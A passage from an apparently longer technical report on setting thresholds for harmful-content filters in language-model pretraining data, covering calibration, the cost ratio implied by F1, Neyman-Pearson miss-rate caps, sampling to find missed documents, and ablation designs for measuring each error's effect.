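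Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested rebalancing on five datasets of tables rather than text. Discarding examples of the common class until the two classes were equal in size raised calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency, from 0.052 to 0.186. F1 rose slightly, from 0.530 to 0.555, so anyone looking only at F1 would have thought that rebalancing helped.

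The damage was worst on the dataset most like a harm-filtering problem, which had 70 common examples for each rare one. Calibration error there rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of this increase to the small training set that remained, about 50 examples, because a comparison model trained on equally few did just as badly. But Liu balanced the comparison model's data too, so the test cannot separate the effect of the small sample from that of the false base rate.

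Liu also found that the formula does not correct a model trained with SMOTE, a method that adds artificial examples of the rare class by blending real ones. The artificial examples change what the rare class looks like, and the formula adjusts only for how common the class is. A scorer trained on harmful documents written by a language model would probably have the same problem.

Measuring the probabilities directly is safer. The developer draws random documents from each score band, gets adjudicated labels for them, and uses the harmful share as that band's probability of harm. Elkan similarly recommends keeping the ranking and finding the cut-off by experiment when a classifier ranks examples well but gives poor probabilities. A developer can also fit a smooth curve (Platt scaling) or a rising step function (isotonic regression) from scores to labels. These methods cut the calibration error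 of Liu's SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021 and 0.025, respectively.

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warn against uncritically applying Platt scaling after discarding examples of the more common class. They consider it potentially suitable only where it would also have worked on a model trained on the full data.

When the cost ratio is high, the developer has to read many documents because the relevant probabilities are so small. At a ratio of 200, the developer needs to know whether more or less than 0.5 percent of the documents in a band are harmful. Reading 300 documents from the 0.1 to 0.3 band of the invented corpus would turn up about three harmful ones, too few to be sure.

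### The cost judgment inside F1

The threshold with the highest F1 also minimizes total cost for a particular ratio of the two error costs, and that ratio can be calculated. Choosing a threshold by F1 therefore doesn't avoid the question of costs, though it appears to. Rathi and Radford chose theirs this way for most of their experiments, "to most fairly maximize the precision-recall tradeoff".

The bottom of the F1 fraction is the number of documents removed plus the number of harmful documents in the corpus. Removing one more document with probability p of being harmful therefore adds 1 to the bottom and, on average, 2p to the top. F1 rises only if 2p is greater than the current F1. With calibrated scores, the best cut-off is therefore half of the best achievable F1, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved. Setting F1 ÷ 2 equal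 to 1 ÷ (1 + R) gives the implied cost ratio:

R = (2 − F1) ÷ F1.

*Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) derives the same ratio differently, by showing that maximizing F1 amounts to minimizing total cost when a miss costs 1 − F1/2 and a false positive costs F1/2.

The highest F1 in the invented corpus is 0.65, at a threshold of 0.7, so a developer who picks this threshold in effect treats a miss as only about 2.1 times as bad as an over-removal. This threshold leaves 36.5 percent of the harmful documents in the corpus.

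The implied ratio falls as the scorer improves. It is 9 when the best F1 is 0.2, 3 when it is 0.5, and about 1.1 at 0.941, the F1 of Rathi and Radford's document classifier. A developer who maximizes F1 therefore acts as if a better classifier made a missed document less dangerous, which it doesn't. The ratio also can't fall below 1, so F1 is equally unsuitable for someone who thinks over-removal is the worse error.

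Lipton and colleagues describe two more odd consequences. Whether the filter should remove a document depends on what else is in the batch. It should remove a document with a 10 percent probability of harm if every other document has a lower probability, but keep it if the batch contains many documents at 50 percent, which put the cut-off close to one third. And if a useless scorer gives every document the same score, removing everything maximizes F1.

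Other measures also have implicit cost ratios. In the table, F2 is a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight, and balanced accuracy is the average of the filter's accuracy on harmful documents and its accuracy on harmless ones.

| Measure to maximize | Best threshold in the invented corpus | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.7 or 0.9 (tied) | 1 |
| F1 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| F2 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
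| Balanced accuracy | 0.1 | 191 |

Switching from F1 to F2 moves the threshold in the direction a cautious developer would want, but the ratio of 6.2 is still a by-product of the scorer and the corpus. Ferrer also objects that when two filters have the same expected cost, with misses weighted as the F-measure weights them, the measure gives a higher score to the one that removes more documents, whether or not it removes the right ones. Ferrer wants developers to set the costs openly, with experts on the task.

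Like Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text out of a real corpus. They considered using the threshold that maximizes F1. Their document classifier had an F1 of 0.78, which implies a cost ratio of about 1.6 at that threshold, and 15 percent of medical documents would have remained in the corpus. They judged this too many, so they instead removed the highest-scoring documents up to 20 percent of all tokens. In their test set, this removed 99 percent of medical documents, but only 45 percent of what was removed was medical.

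By these figures, the deeper cut removed about six additional non-medical documents for each additional medical one, compared with the F1-maximizing threshold. It was therefore the better choice only if missing a medical document is, on average, more than about six times as bad as removing a non-medical one.

Glarou and Jaggi also used the same classifier to select some of the removed documents and, at intervals during pretraining, trained the model to predict them less well. Including a non-medical document in this set does more damage than only removing it from the training data, because the model is trained against its contents. For this set, they used the same scores but a much higher threshold, with a precision of 94 percent and a recall of 51 percent.

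### When a single ratio is not enough

The simple rule assigns the same cost to every miss and the same cost to every over-removal, but the comparison between keeping and removing works just as well with costs specific to each document. Elkan's bank loses the amount of any fraudulent payment it approves, so it should refuse large payments at a lower probability of fraud than small ones. Similarly, a developer might treat a miss as 1,000 times as costly as an over-removal for weapon instructions and 5 times as costly for insults. The developer would then remove weapon instructions above a probability of 0.1 percent and insults above 17 percent. This requires a scorer that distinguishes types or degrees of harm.

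If only average costs are available, they should be averaged over documents that score near the threshold. The most dangerous texts may be so explicit that they score near 1 and any sensible threshold removes them. Including them in the average would make a typical miss look worse than it is and push the threshold too low.

The cost of an over-removal can even be negative. Dolma's stricter toxicity filter, which improved capability, may be an example. If the harmless text it removed was making the model worse, removing that text was right at any cost ratio. Elkan's rule would not apply in that case, because it requires an error to cost more than the corresponding correct decision.

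A more radical answer is to drop the labels "harmful" and "harmless" and estimate each document's effect on the model. Rathi and Radford suggest researching this with attribution methods, which estimate how much a given piece of training text contributed to a capability. The developer would then remove a document if its expected net effect was negative.

The assumption that costs add up is harder to drop. At a ratio of 200, leaving the invented corpus unfiltered costs as much as 10.39 million over-removals, while deleting every document costs as much as 9.95 million. This implies that no training data is better than unfiltered data. The absurd result comes from assigning the same cost to losing the last harmless document as to losing the first, even though the first is easy to replace and the last is not.

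The harm from misses may not grow in proportion to their number either, since the effect of harmful text can level off once the model has seen enough of it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model acquires a dangerous ability only if more than 1,000 harmful documents remain in the invented corpus. Thresholds from 0.9 down to 0.3 all leave more than that, so they remove harmless text without preventing the ability. The only sensible choices are a threshold of 0.1, if preventing the ability is worth 449,000 over-removals, and no filter at all, if it isn't. If every miss had the same cost, the best threshold would instead move through every step in between as that cost rose.

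When the costs of individual errors do not simply sum to the total, the developer has to estimate the total cost at each threshold, for example from training runs, and choose the threshold where it is lowest. The cost ratio can still guide small adjustments if it compares one more miss with one more over-removal at the current threshold. A ratio measured at a threshold of 0.7 may be wrong at 0.3. The developer should also compare thresholds that are far apart, because there can be more than one threshold where any small change raises the total cost.

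Finally, the rule needs both costs in one unit, but harmful answers and exam scores have no common unit. An exchange rate, such as two exam points for each percentage point of harmful answers, would provide one, but somebody has to choose it. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, note that experts often cannot supply such costs and that assigning them is sometimes immoral. One workaround they mention is to weight the errors by how rare each class is. In the invented corpus, this produces the same ratio of 191 as balanced accuracy, which reflects only the ratio of harmless to harmful text. They also describe an approach that needs no exchange rate, which is to cap the rate of the more serious error and then minimize the rate of the other.

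## What if a developer can only say how many misses are tolerable?

A developer who can't say how many harmless documents they would give up to avoid one miss may still be able to say that the filter must not leave in more than 5 percent of the harmful documents. Statisticians use the term Neyman-Pearson classification for capping one error rate and minimizing the other, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the same idea for hypothesis testing. For a harm filter, this usually means capping the miss rate and choosing the highest threshold that stays within the cap.

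A cap on misses is useful when the harm from errors is hard to measure. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the example of disease screening, where a wrong result can cause anxiety and pain.

Papers on this method call the capped error the "type I error", but the term can refer to either false positives or false negatives. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) equates it with the false positive rate, while *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) equates it with the false negative rate. In both papers, it is the error on the class numbered 0. For a harm filter, class 0 should be the harmful documents. A developer who made the harmless documents class 0 would cap over-removals and leave misses uncapped.

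### Setting the threshold

The developer needs a held-out sample of harmful documents, which careful readers have labeled and nobody has used to train the scorer. Suppose the sample has 1,000 documents and the developer can tolerate missing at most 5 percent of harmful documents. The obvious method is to set the threshold so that 50 documents in the sample score below it.

This method breaks the cap about half the time. If the sample contains unusually many low-scoring documents, the threshold comes out lower than necessary. If it contains unusually few, the threshold comes out too high, and more than 5 percent of the harmful documents in the corpus pass the filter. The two outcomes are about equally likely. Tong and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 simulated datasets, and only about half of the resulting classifiers stayed within the cap. Cross-validation, which averages the error over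 several parts of the data, did no better. A larger sample makes the typical violation smaller but barely less frequent.

Their remedy, the umbrella algorithm, works with any scorer. It asks for two numbers: the cap, α, and the chance of breaking the cap that the developer will accept, δ. The developer scores the n held-out harmful documents, sorts them from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score. The right k is the largest one for which

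P[Binomial(n, α) < k] ≤ δ.

Binomial(n, α) is the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. To see where the coin comes in, picture the score below which exactly a share α of all harmful documents fall. Each held-out document has a chance α of landing below that score. The threshold is too high only if the k-th lowest document lies above it, which happens only when fewer than k documents landed below. (Tong and colleagues count k from the other end, because a high score in their notation means the class without the cap.)

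With n = 1,000 and both α and δ at 5 percent, k is 39. The threshold leaves 38 of the held-out documents (3.8 percent) below it, whereas the obvious method leaves 50. This safety margin cuts the chance of exceeding the cap from about 54 percent to under 5 percent.

The margin has to be wider in small samples. With 100 held-out documents, only one may fall below the threshold, and with 59, none may. Below 59 even the lowest score in the sample is not safe enough. The chance that no held-out document lands in the bottom α is (1 − α)ⁿ, and this must not exceed δ, so

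n ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α).

A cap of 0.1 percent, with δ still at 5 percent, requires at least 2,995 harmful documents. A developer filtering for something as rare as weapon instructions may not have that many. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem in *Neyman-Pearson classification* with a lung cancer dataset that had only 31 patients in the class they wanted to protect. They offer a variant with no minimum sample size, but it assumes that the measurements behind the scores follow bell curves. A tight cap puts the threshold far out in the tail of those curves, where a small sample gives little evidence about whether the assumption holds.

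Small samples also cause the filter to remove more harmless text. In the invented corpus of 10 million documents, a threshold of 0.3 misses 7.6 percent of the harmful documents, which is within a 10 percent cap. With 100 held-out documents, the algorithm lets at most four fall below the threshold, so it would accept 0.3 only about 12 percent of the time. Otherwise, it would nearly always drop to 0.1, which would remove another 297,000 harmless documents. With 1,000 held-out documents, it would accept 0.3 about 84 percent of the time.

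Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, found the same trade-off in lawsuits, where a party may have to find, say, 80 percent of the relevant documents in a large collection. They use essentially the same rule to decide when the search can stop. With a sample of 14 relevant documents, the search can't stop until it has found all 14. With a sample of 457, it can stop after finding 380, or 83 percent. For one topic in their experiments, the worst-case cost of the whole review was 14 times higher with a sample of 14 relevant documents than with 30.

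### What a cap costs

Suppose the developer knows the true share of harmful documents in each score band of the invented corpus and so needs no safety margin. For each cap, the table shows the highest of the five thresholds that stays within it.

| Cap on the miss rate | Threshold | Actual miss rate | Over-removals | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 17.2% | 57,000 | 4 to 19 |
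| 10% | 0.3 | 7.6% | 152,000 | 19 to 99 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 1.8% | 449,000 | 99 to 9,999 |

The last column gives the cost ratios at which the same threshold would minimize total cost. Moving from 0.3 to 0.1 removes 99 harmless documents for each harmful one caught, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as an over-removal. A developer who picks a 5 percent cap acts as if this were true, perhaps without having thought about it.

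Any cap implies a cost ratio. Feng and colleagues explain that the ideal classifier under a cap has the same form as the one that minimizes total cost, because both compare a document's probability of harm with a cut-off. If the cap leads to a cut-off of p*, the implied ratio is (1 − p*) ÷ p*.

Lowering the cap on misses can sharply increase the number of harmless documents removed. To meet a 1 percent cap, the filter would have to catch about 430 of the 950 harmful documents that score below 0.1. In that band, there are 9,999 harmless documents for each harmful one. Unless the scorer can tell documents apart within the band, the filter would remove another 4.3 million harmless documents, close to half the corpus.

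Before settling on a cap for misses, the developer should check how many false alarms it would bring. Tong and colleagues designed a chart for this purpose, which shows a range for the other error at each possible cap. They tried it on data about the onset of state-led mass killings, with 60 onsets among 6,365 observations. They suggest that if political scientists wanted a false alarm rate of at most 40 percent, a 20 percent cap on missed onsets might be reasonable. Here the tolerable number of false alarms determined the cap, so choosing it still required an implicit judgment about how bad misses are relative to false alarms.

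The threshold set by a cap also doesn't depend on how common harmful text is. If an earlier filter had already removed half the harmful documents from every score band, the miss rate at each threshold would be the same. A 5 percent cap would still require a threshold of 0.1, but each extra harmful document caught would mean removing 198 harmless ones instead of 99. A developer who instead used a cost ratio of 150 would raise the threshold to 0.3.

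A cap on the miss rate also doesn't limit the number of misses. Five percent of the harmful documents in the invented corpus is about 2,600, and in a corpus ten times as large it would be about 26,000. If the damage depends on the number of harmful documents rather than their share, as it did in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments, the cap must tighten as the corpus grows.

Removing a fixed share of documents, as Apertus does, instead limits how much text the developer loses but doesn't control the miss rate. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 5 percent of the text for the final stage of pretraining, at a threshold of 0.0105, but neither number measures the share of harmful text it caught. Even a very large cut doesn't guarantee a low miss rate. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a quality classifier that removed 45 percent of sentences but left in 69.3 percent of those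 that other filters had marked as harmful. Deleting sentences at random would have left in only about 55 percent.

### What can break the guarantee

The umbrella algorithm's guarantee depends on the held-out documents being independent, typical examples of the harmful documents in the corpus. Mislabeling can violate this condition. If some documents labeled harmful are really harmless, they will mostly have low scores and so lower the threshold. Yao and colleagues found that the cap on misses still holds in this case, but there are many more false alarms.

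In one of their simulated examples, 15 percent of the documents in each labeled class belong to the other class. A cut-off that appears to miss 5 percent of the capped class actually misses about 0.6 percent, and it wrongly flags 70 percent of the other class. With correct labels, a cut-off could have met the 5 percent limit while wrongly flagging only 36 percent.

Their adjusted algorithm estimates how far the apparent miss rate exceeds the true one. Let m₀ be the share of documents labeled harmful that really are, and m₁ the share of documents labeled harmless that are really harmful. At any threshold, the excess is

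(1 − m₀) ÷ (m₀ − m₁) × (share of "harmful" documents removed − share of "harmless" documents removed).

The algorithm subtracts this from its upper limit on the apparent miss rate and picks the highest threshold at which the result is within the cap. The developer has to supply m₀ and m₁, and should err towards underestimating mislabeling, because in simulations the miss rate exceeded the cap too often even when the estimates were right on average.

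The correction assumes that mislabeled documents are otherwise typical of their true class, which is doubtful for harmful text. Readers are more likely to overlook subtle fraud than an open threat, and a scorer probably gives the fraud a low score too. The overlooked documents never enter the harmful sample, so the true miss rate can exceed the cap without anyone noticing. Labeling errors also matter more in small samples. With 59 documents and a 5 percent cap, the lowest score sets the threshold, so a single recipe mislabeled as harmful could make the filter remove most of the corpus.

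The guarantee can also fail if the sample differs from the corpus, but not if they differ only in the proportion of harmful text. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, studied posts about strikes on the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, where censors had deleted many reports of real strikes. Ordinary classifiers missed 67 to 100 percent of the real reports that remained. With misses capped at 20 percent, the same kinds of classifier missed 15 to 20 percent. Censorship changes how common such reports are, but the cap depends only on how those reports score. A developer can therefore use the umbrella algorithm without knowing the base rate, which is needed to convert scores to probabilities.

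However, the harmful documents in the held-out sample must be of the same kind as those in the corpus. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), which lets a classifier leave uncertain cases undecided so that it can limit both errors at once, relies on the same condition. A held-out sample written by a language model, like the test set of Chen and colleagues, would probably not meet this condition. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) covers cases where both classes have changed. Its method may exceed the cap by a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of capped-class examples from the new setting, so the developer still needs harmful documents from the corpus itself.

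Reusing the sample can also make recall look higher than it is. Lewis and colleagues show that a search that stops the first time its estimated recall passes the target will, on average, fall short of the target, because a chance overestimate is enough to stop it. A developer who retrains the scorer until one version passes on the same held-out documents makes the same mistake.

### Finding the documents the filter missed

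Developers can easily create the worst mismatch by accident, because the quickest way to collect harmful documents is to read what a filter has already flagged, and those are the ones it is good at catching. If the harmful sample in the invented corpus came only from documents scoring 0.5 or more, a threshold of 0.5 would appear to miss nothing, when it actually misses 17.2 percent.

If a filter has several stages, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, a developer who tests only the last stage will similarly overlook the harmful documents that earlier stages miss. If a word list misses 10 percent of the harmful documents and the classifier misses 5 percent of the rest, the whole filter misses 14.5 percent.

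In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9 percent of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95 percent of comments correctly, and 58 percent of those it removed were toxic. But it caught only a third of the toxic comments, and reading the removed comments could not have revealed the two thirds it missed.

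To find misses, somebody has to read documents that the filter kept. Glarou and Jaggi had a language model label 50,000 documents from their corpus as medical or not, choosing them at random so that low-scoring documents had a fair chance of appearing. This works for a common topic, but 50,000 random documents from the invented corpus would include only about 260 harmful ones. Estimating the number of misses at a threshold of 0.5 to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence, would take a random sample of about 106,000 kept documents.

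Stratified sampling requires reading fewer documents than simple random sampling. The developer reads a random sample from each score band below the threshold, multiplies each harmful share by the size of its band, and adds up the results to estimate the total number of misses. If the 0.3 to 0.5 band holds 100,000 documents and 50 of the 1,000 sampled are harmful, the band contains about 5,000 misses. If the developer divides the sample optimally among the three bands below 0.5, about 26,000 documents would give the same precision as a simple random sample of 106,000.

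Wei and colleagues reduced labeling by up to half in their experiments. They recommend dividing the documents into score bands of equal size, labeling a small pilot sample from each, and then labeling more from the bands where the pilot suggests that labels vary most. A poor scorer makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias it, because people make the final judgment. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a similar test on notes from a central bank's meetings with firms, where few paragraphs concerned wages. Sampling equally from ten score bands reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

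The umbrella algorithm's simple count does not work for such a sample, because a harmful document from a large band may represent thousands of others and one from a small band only a few dozen. The developer can instead calculate an upper confidence limit for the miss rate at each threshold and choose the highest threshold whose limit is within the cap. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) warns that the usual estimate of recall can be seriously biased when relevant documents are very rare and samples are small.

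The lowest band remains the hardest to check because it is so large. If 3,000 random documents scoring below 0.1 contained no harmful ones, the developer could be 95 percent confident only that the harmful share was below about 0.1 percent. In a band of 9.5 million documents, that allows for about 9,500 misses, which is ten times the true number and more than in the two bands above it combined. To show that a threshold of 0.1 meets a 5 percent cap, the developer would need a sample of about 11,000 documents with no harmful ones. A sample of that size would probably contain at least one, so the developer should plan for a larger sample from the start.

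A language model could do most of this reading, but its mistakes would then matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000, it would produce about ten false alarms for every real miss in the lowest band. People could catch these false alarms by checking the few documents it flagged, but that wouldn't reveal the harmful documents it overlooked.

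## How can training runs measure the cost of each error separately?

Careful reading can show how many harmful documents a filter misses and how many harmless ones it removes, but measuring how these errors affect a model requires training runs. Developers usually run a threshold sweep, as Chen and colleagues did, training a model at each of several thresholds and comparing the models. A sweep measures the filter's overall effect, but it can't separate the effect of missing harmful documents from the effect of removing harmless ones.

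### Why a threshold sweep is not enough

In the invented corpus of 10 million documents, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 removes another 5,000 harmful documents and 95,000 harmless ones. Suppose the developer trains a model at each threshold, and the rate of harmful answers is one percentage point lower at 0.3. Let h be the average contribution of one of the harmful documents to that rate, and g the average contribution of one of the harmless ones. The two runs show only that

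5,000 × h + 95,000 × g = 1 point.

We can't tell from this result alone whether removing the harmful documents accounts for the whole improvement, or whether some of it came from removing harmless text, such as crime reporting, that also made the model more willing to discuss crimes. In the first case, a better scorer could get the same improvement by removing 5,000 documents instead of 100,000. In the second, a better scorer would lose part of the improvement because it would keep the harmless text.

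A third threshold adds a second equation. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 removes 10,000 harmful and 40,000 harmless documents. Two equations are enough to find h and g only if both are the same in the two score bands. But harmful documents scored 0.6 probably differ from those scored 0.4, and so do harmless ones, so each new threshold adds two unknowns along with its one equation.

The same problem affects capability. If an exam score doesn't change, the removed documents may have been irrelevant to it, or the loss of useful text may have canceled out the benefit of losing bad text. When Dolma's stricter toxicity filter improved capability, the sweep could not show which of the removed sentences had been reducing it.

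### Why the average harmful document is a poor guide

A developer could avoid the problem of mixed documents and isolate the effect of harmful text by training one model with a collection of known harmful documents and one without. But much of that text would probably score well above the threshold. Of the 51,950 harmful documents in the invented corpus, 33,000 score at least 0.7, but the choice between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3 depends only on the 5,000 that score between them.

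Suppose that each harmful document left in the training data does as much damage as 100 over-removals if it scores 0.7 or more, and as much as 10 if it scores less. The average over all harmful documents is then about 67. A developer who applied this average to every harmful document would set the threshold at 0.3 instead of the correct 0.5. The lower threshold would remove 95,000 more harmless documents to prevent damage equal to only 50,000 over-removals.

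The error could also be in the opposite direction. Some harmful documents get low scores because they are mild. Others get low scores because they are written in slang, in code or in a language the scorer handles badly, and these could be as dangerous as anything above the threshold.

An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* offers some evidence that a convenient sample can mislead. The researchers tested their models on questions about biological threats that experts had written from a collection of scientific papers. They later fine-tuned the models on the 80,000 removed documents with the highest classifier scores and, for comparison, on the scientific papers, using 150 million tokens each time. The papers raised accuracy noticeably more than even these highest-scoring documents, so a developer who used such papers to represent a typical miss would overstate its cost. Documents near the threshold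 would presumably have raised accuracy less still, though nobody fine-tuned a model on those.

The damage from one more miss may also depend on how many misses are already in the data, so the experiment should start from the filter the developer intends to use.

### Four training runs instead of two

A developer can measure the effect of each type of error separately by running an ablation, which is a set of training runs that differ in one ingredient. The ablation uses documents from a score band around the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the band might run from 0.3 to 0.7 and hold 150,000 documents. Careful readers judge whether each one is harmful. They find 5,000 misses (harmful documents below the threshold) and 40,000 over-removals (harmless documents above it). The developer then trains four models, or arms, on data that differ only in whether these two groups are included. The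 scores in this table are invented.

| Arm | 5,000 misses | 40,000 over-removals | Harmful answers | Biology exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter as it stands | In | Out | 12.0% | 60.0% |
| Misses removed | Out | Out | 10.0% | 59.8% |
| Over-removals restored | In | In | 11.6% | 61.0% |
| Both corrected | Out | In | 10.0% | 60.8% |

In the table, the misses raise the rate of harmful answers by 2.0 points when the over-removals are left out of the training data and by 1.6 points when they are restored. The average is 1.8 points, or 0.36 points per 1,000 misses. The misses also raise the biology score by 0.2 points, a small benefit that the developer should subtract from the harm they do. Restoring the over-removals raises the biology score by 1.0 point with or without the misses, or 0.025 points per 1,000 documents.

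The arm with both corrections shows whether the effects depend on each other. They do slightly here, since the misses did less damage once the harmless text was restored. This arm also shows how well a model would do with a perfect scorer in this band, and so how much a developer could gain from improving the scorer.

Every arm also contributes to both estimates, which makes the design efficient. If results vary between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of σ, and each arm has n runs, the standard error of each estimated effect is σ ÷ √n. Two separate experiments, one for misses and one for over-removals, would use the same total number of runs if each had two arms of n runs, but their standard errors would be σ × √(2 ÷ n), about 41 percent larger.

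Labeling the band is expensive, and labeling mistakes shrink the measured effects. Suppose a language model labels the 100,000 documents below the threshold, finds all 5,000 misses and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless documents. Those 950 false flags would make up 16 percent of the supposed misses. Human readers could check the flagged documents, about 6,000 in total, at a manageable cost. The developer can also label a random sample of the band and scale up the result.

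### Replacing what is taken out

After removing 5,000 misses, the developer has to decide whether to replace them. Without replacements, the arm trains on slightly less text. If general web pages replace them, the arm may contain less text about crime or biology, and a change in the results could come from that difference in topics.

Matched random replacement avoids this. For each removed document, the developer randomly picks a harmless one of similar length, source, language and subject. The comparison then isolates the effect of the harmful content in the misses. For estimating a filter's practical downsides, though, the better replacement is whatever text would fill the gap in the real training run. A developer who has the budget should try both.

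A control run that removes the same amount of text at random is also worthwhile, because it shows how much the results change when no particular kind of document is missing. In *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), removing selected fine-tuning examples lowered the success rate of an attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 11.7 to 7.0 percent. Removing equally many examples at random lowered it to 9.7 percent. Without the control, the researchers would have credited their selection with the whole 4.7-point drop, although random removal alone produced a drop of 2.0 points.

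### Getting a measurable effect

The 5,000 misses make up 0.05 percent of the invented corpus, and variation between runs could easily hide their effect. With a standard deviation of 1 point and three runs per arm, the standard error of an effect is 0.58 points. Only effects larger than about 1.2 points would stand out, so the developer would probably overlook the 1.0-point gain in biology.

One remedy is to raise the dose, for example by including each miss and each restored document four times and dividing the measured effects by four. This works only if the effect is proportional to the dose, which it may not be. Testing at least two doses would show whether it roughly is. Adding different documents of the same kind is better than adding copies, because a model may memorize a repeated document without learning much more from it. Raising the dose also increases both the number of harmful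 documents and their share of the corpus, so the developer has to vary the two separately to learn which one matters.

The other remedy is more runs with different seeds, the random numbers that determine a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Reddy and colleagues trained each model three times, and their reported standard errors imply that attack success rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 7.6 points. One of their models varied even more on a mathematics test, with a standard error of 8.2 points after averaging three runs, so a single run would be an unreliable measure of its performance on that test. Using the same set of seeds in every arm cancels out part of the random variation when the arms are compared.

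### Branching from a shared checkpoint

Four arms with three seeds each require twelve pretraining runs, which is more than most research groups can afford. A full run for *Deep Ignorance*, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, took about 15,600 GPU-hours, so twelve runs of that size would take about 188,000.

The developer can avoid most of this compute by training one model on the filtered data, saving a copy of its weights (a checkpoint), and starting every arm from that copy. If the arms branch off after 500 billion tokens and each trains on 50 billion more, all twelve arms and the shared training together use as much compute as two full runs.

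Documents seen near the end of training may affect the model more than the same documents seen early on, because the model has less time to forget them. Many developers also reserve their best text for the final phase. A branched experiment could therefore overstate both costs, perhaps by different factors. It could also understate the effect of harmful text if that effect builds up over a whole run. One full-length comparison of two arms would provide a check. Repeating a branched experiment with different seeds also measures only the variation that arises after the branching point.

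### Choosing what to test

Each arm needs tests of behavior as well as capability, because filtering can affect the two very differently. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. But when the researchers tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for general harmfulness, the filtered model was only slightly harder to turn harmful by fine-tuning, and it was considerably easier to trick with a prompt containing examples of harmful answers. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, and much less well for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with bad requests. This is tentative, because the models from Maini and colleagues had only 1.7 billion parameters.

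A poorly chosen test can also mask a real effect or show a false one. The researchers used WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the multiple-choice test that Chen and colleagues also used. They found that always picking the longest answer gave 46 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Three other language models could answer 405 of the questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers therefore relied on the remaining 868 questions and on a "cloze" version, in which the model sees no options and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability.

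They also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 harmless questions. Both improved by about 2 points on WMDP-Bio, so the gap between them remained.

It also makes sense to test how easily someone could put the knowledge back into a model whose weights anyone can download. The filtered models still knew less than the unfiltered one after fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the scientific papers, but they could answer many questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A developer who expects users to connect the model to a search engine should count that against the benefit of filtering.

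### The nearest pretraining experiment

Soldaini and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and *Deep Ignorance* all compared whole filters, and none trained the four arms. But *Deep Ignorance* came close to measuring the effect of restoring over-removals.

Its keyword list had 6,178 technical terms, and its classifier examined only the documents that the list flagged. For the strong filter, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. This removed 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36 percent in the final phase, which covered the last 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens. For the weak filter, they again removed every flagged document in the main phase, but in the final phase they used the classifier at a threshold of 0.0105. The classifier removed 4.96 percent of the final-phase documents and returned the other flagged documents, about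 3.9 million, to the training data.

The researchers tested the keyword list on a labeled test set and found 98 percent recall. Precision was 58 percent on scientific and educational text and 44 percent once they added web pages. They report no precision or recall for the classifier, and they did not measure how well either stage worked on the training corpus.

Even the figures for the list may not hold on the web. Recall could be much lower there. All the web pages in the test set came from documents that the list had already flagged, so it could not have missed any of them. The other harmful documents were scientific papers or language-model rewrites of them, and the researchers had built the list from papers in the same collection. Precision does look lower on the web. A large language model judged about 75,000 web pages that the list had flagged and labeled only 11 percent as relevant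 to biological threats.

The researchers also found obvious mistakes among the documents the classifier removed, including a report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an article about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. They say the false positive rate is probably high.

They trained five models. One had no filtering, and the other four covered every combination of using either the list alone or the list plus the classifier in each of the two phases. The table shows accuracy on the two versions of WMDP-Bio and the average over four tests of general ability.

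| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | WMDP-Bio, 868 questions | WMDP-Bio, cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List alone (strong filter) | List alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List alone (weak filter) | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List alone | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

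All four filters sharply reduced knowledge about biological threats, by similar amounts. With 868 questions, an accuracy of 35 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of questions alone. On the cloze version, every filtered model scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so a better filter could not have lowered accuracy much further.

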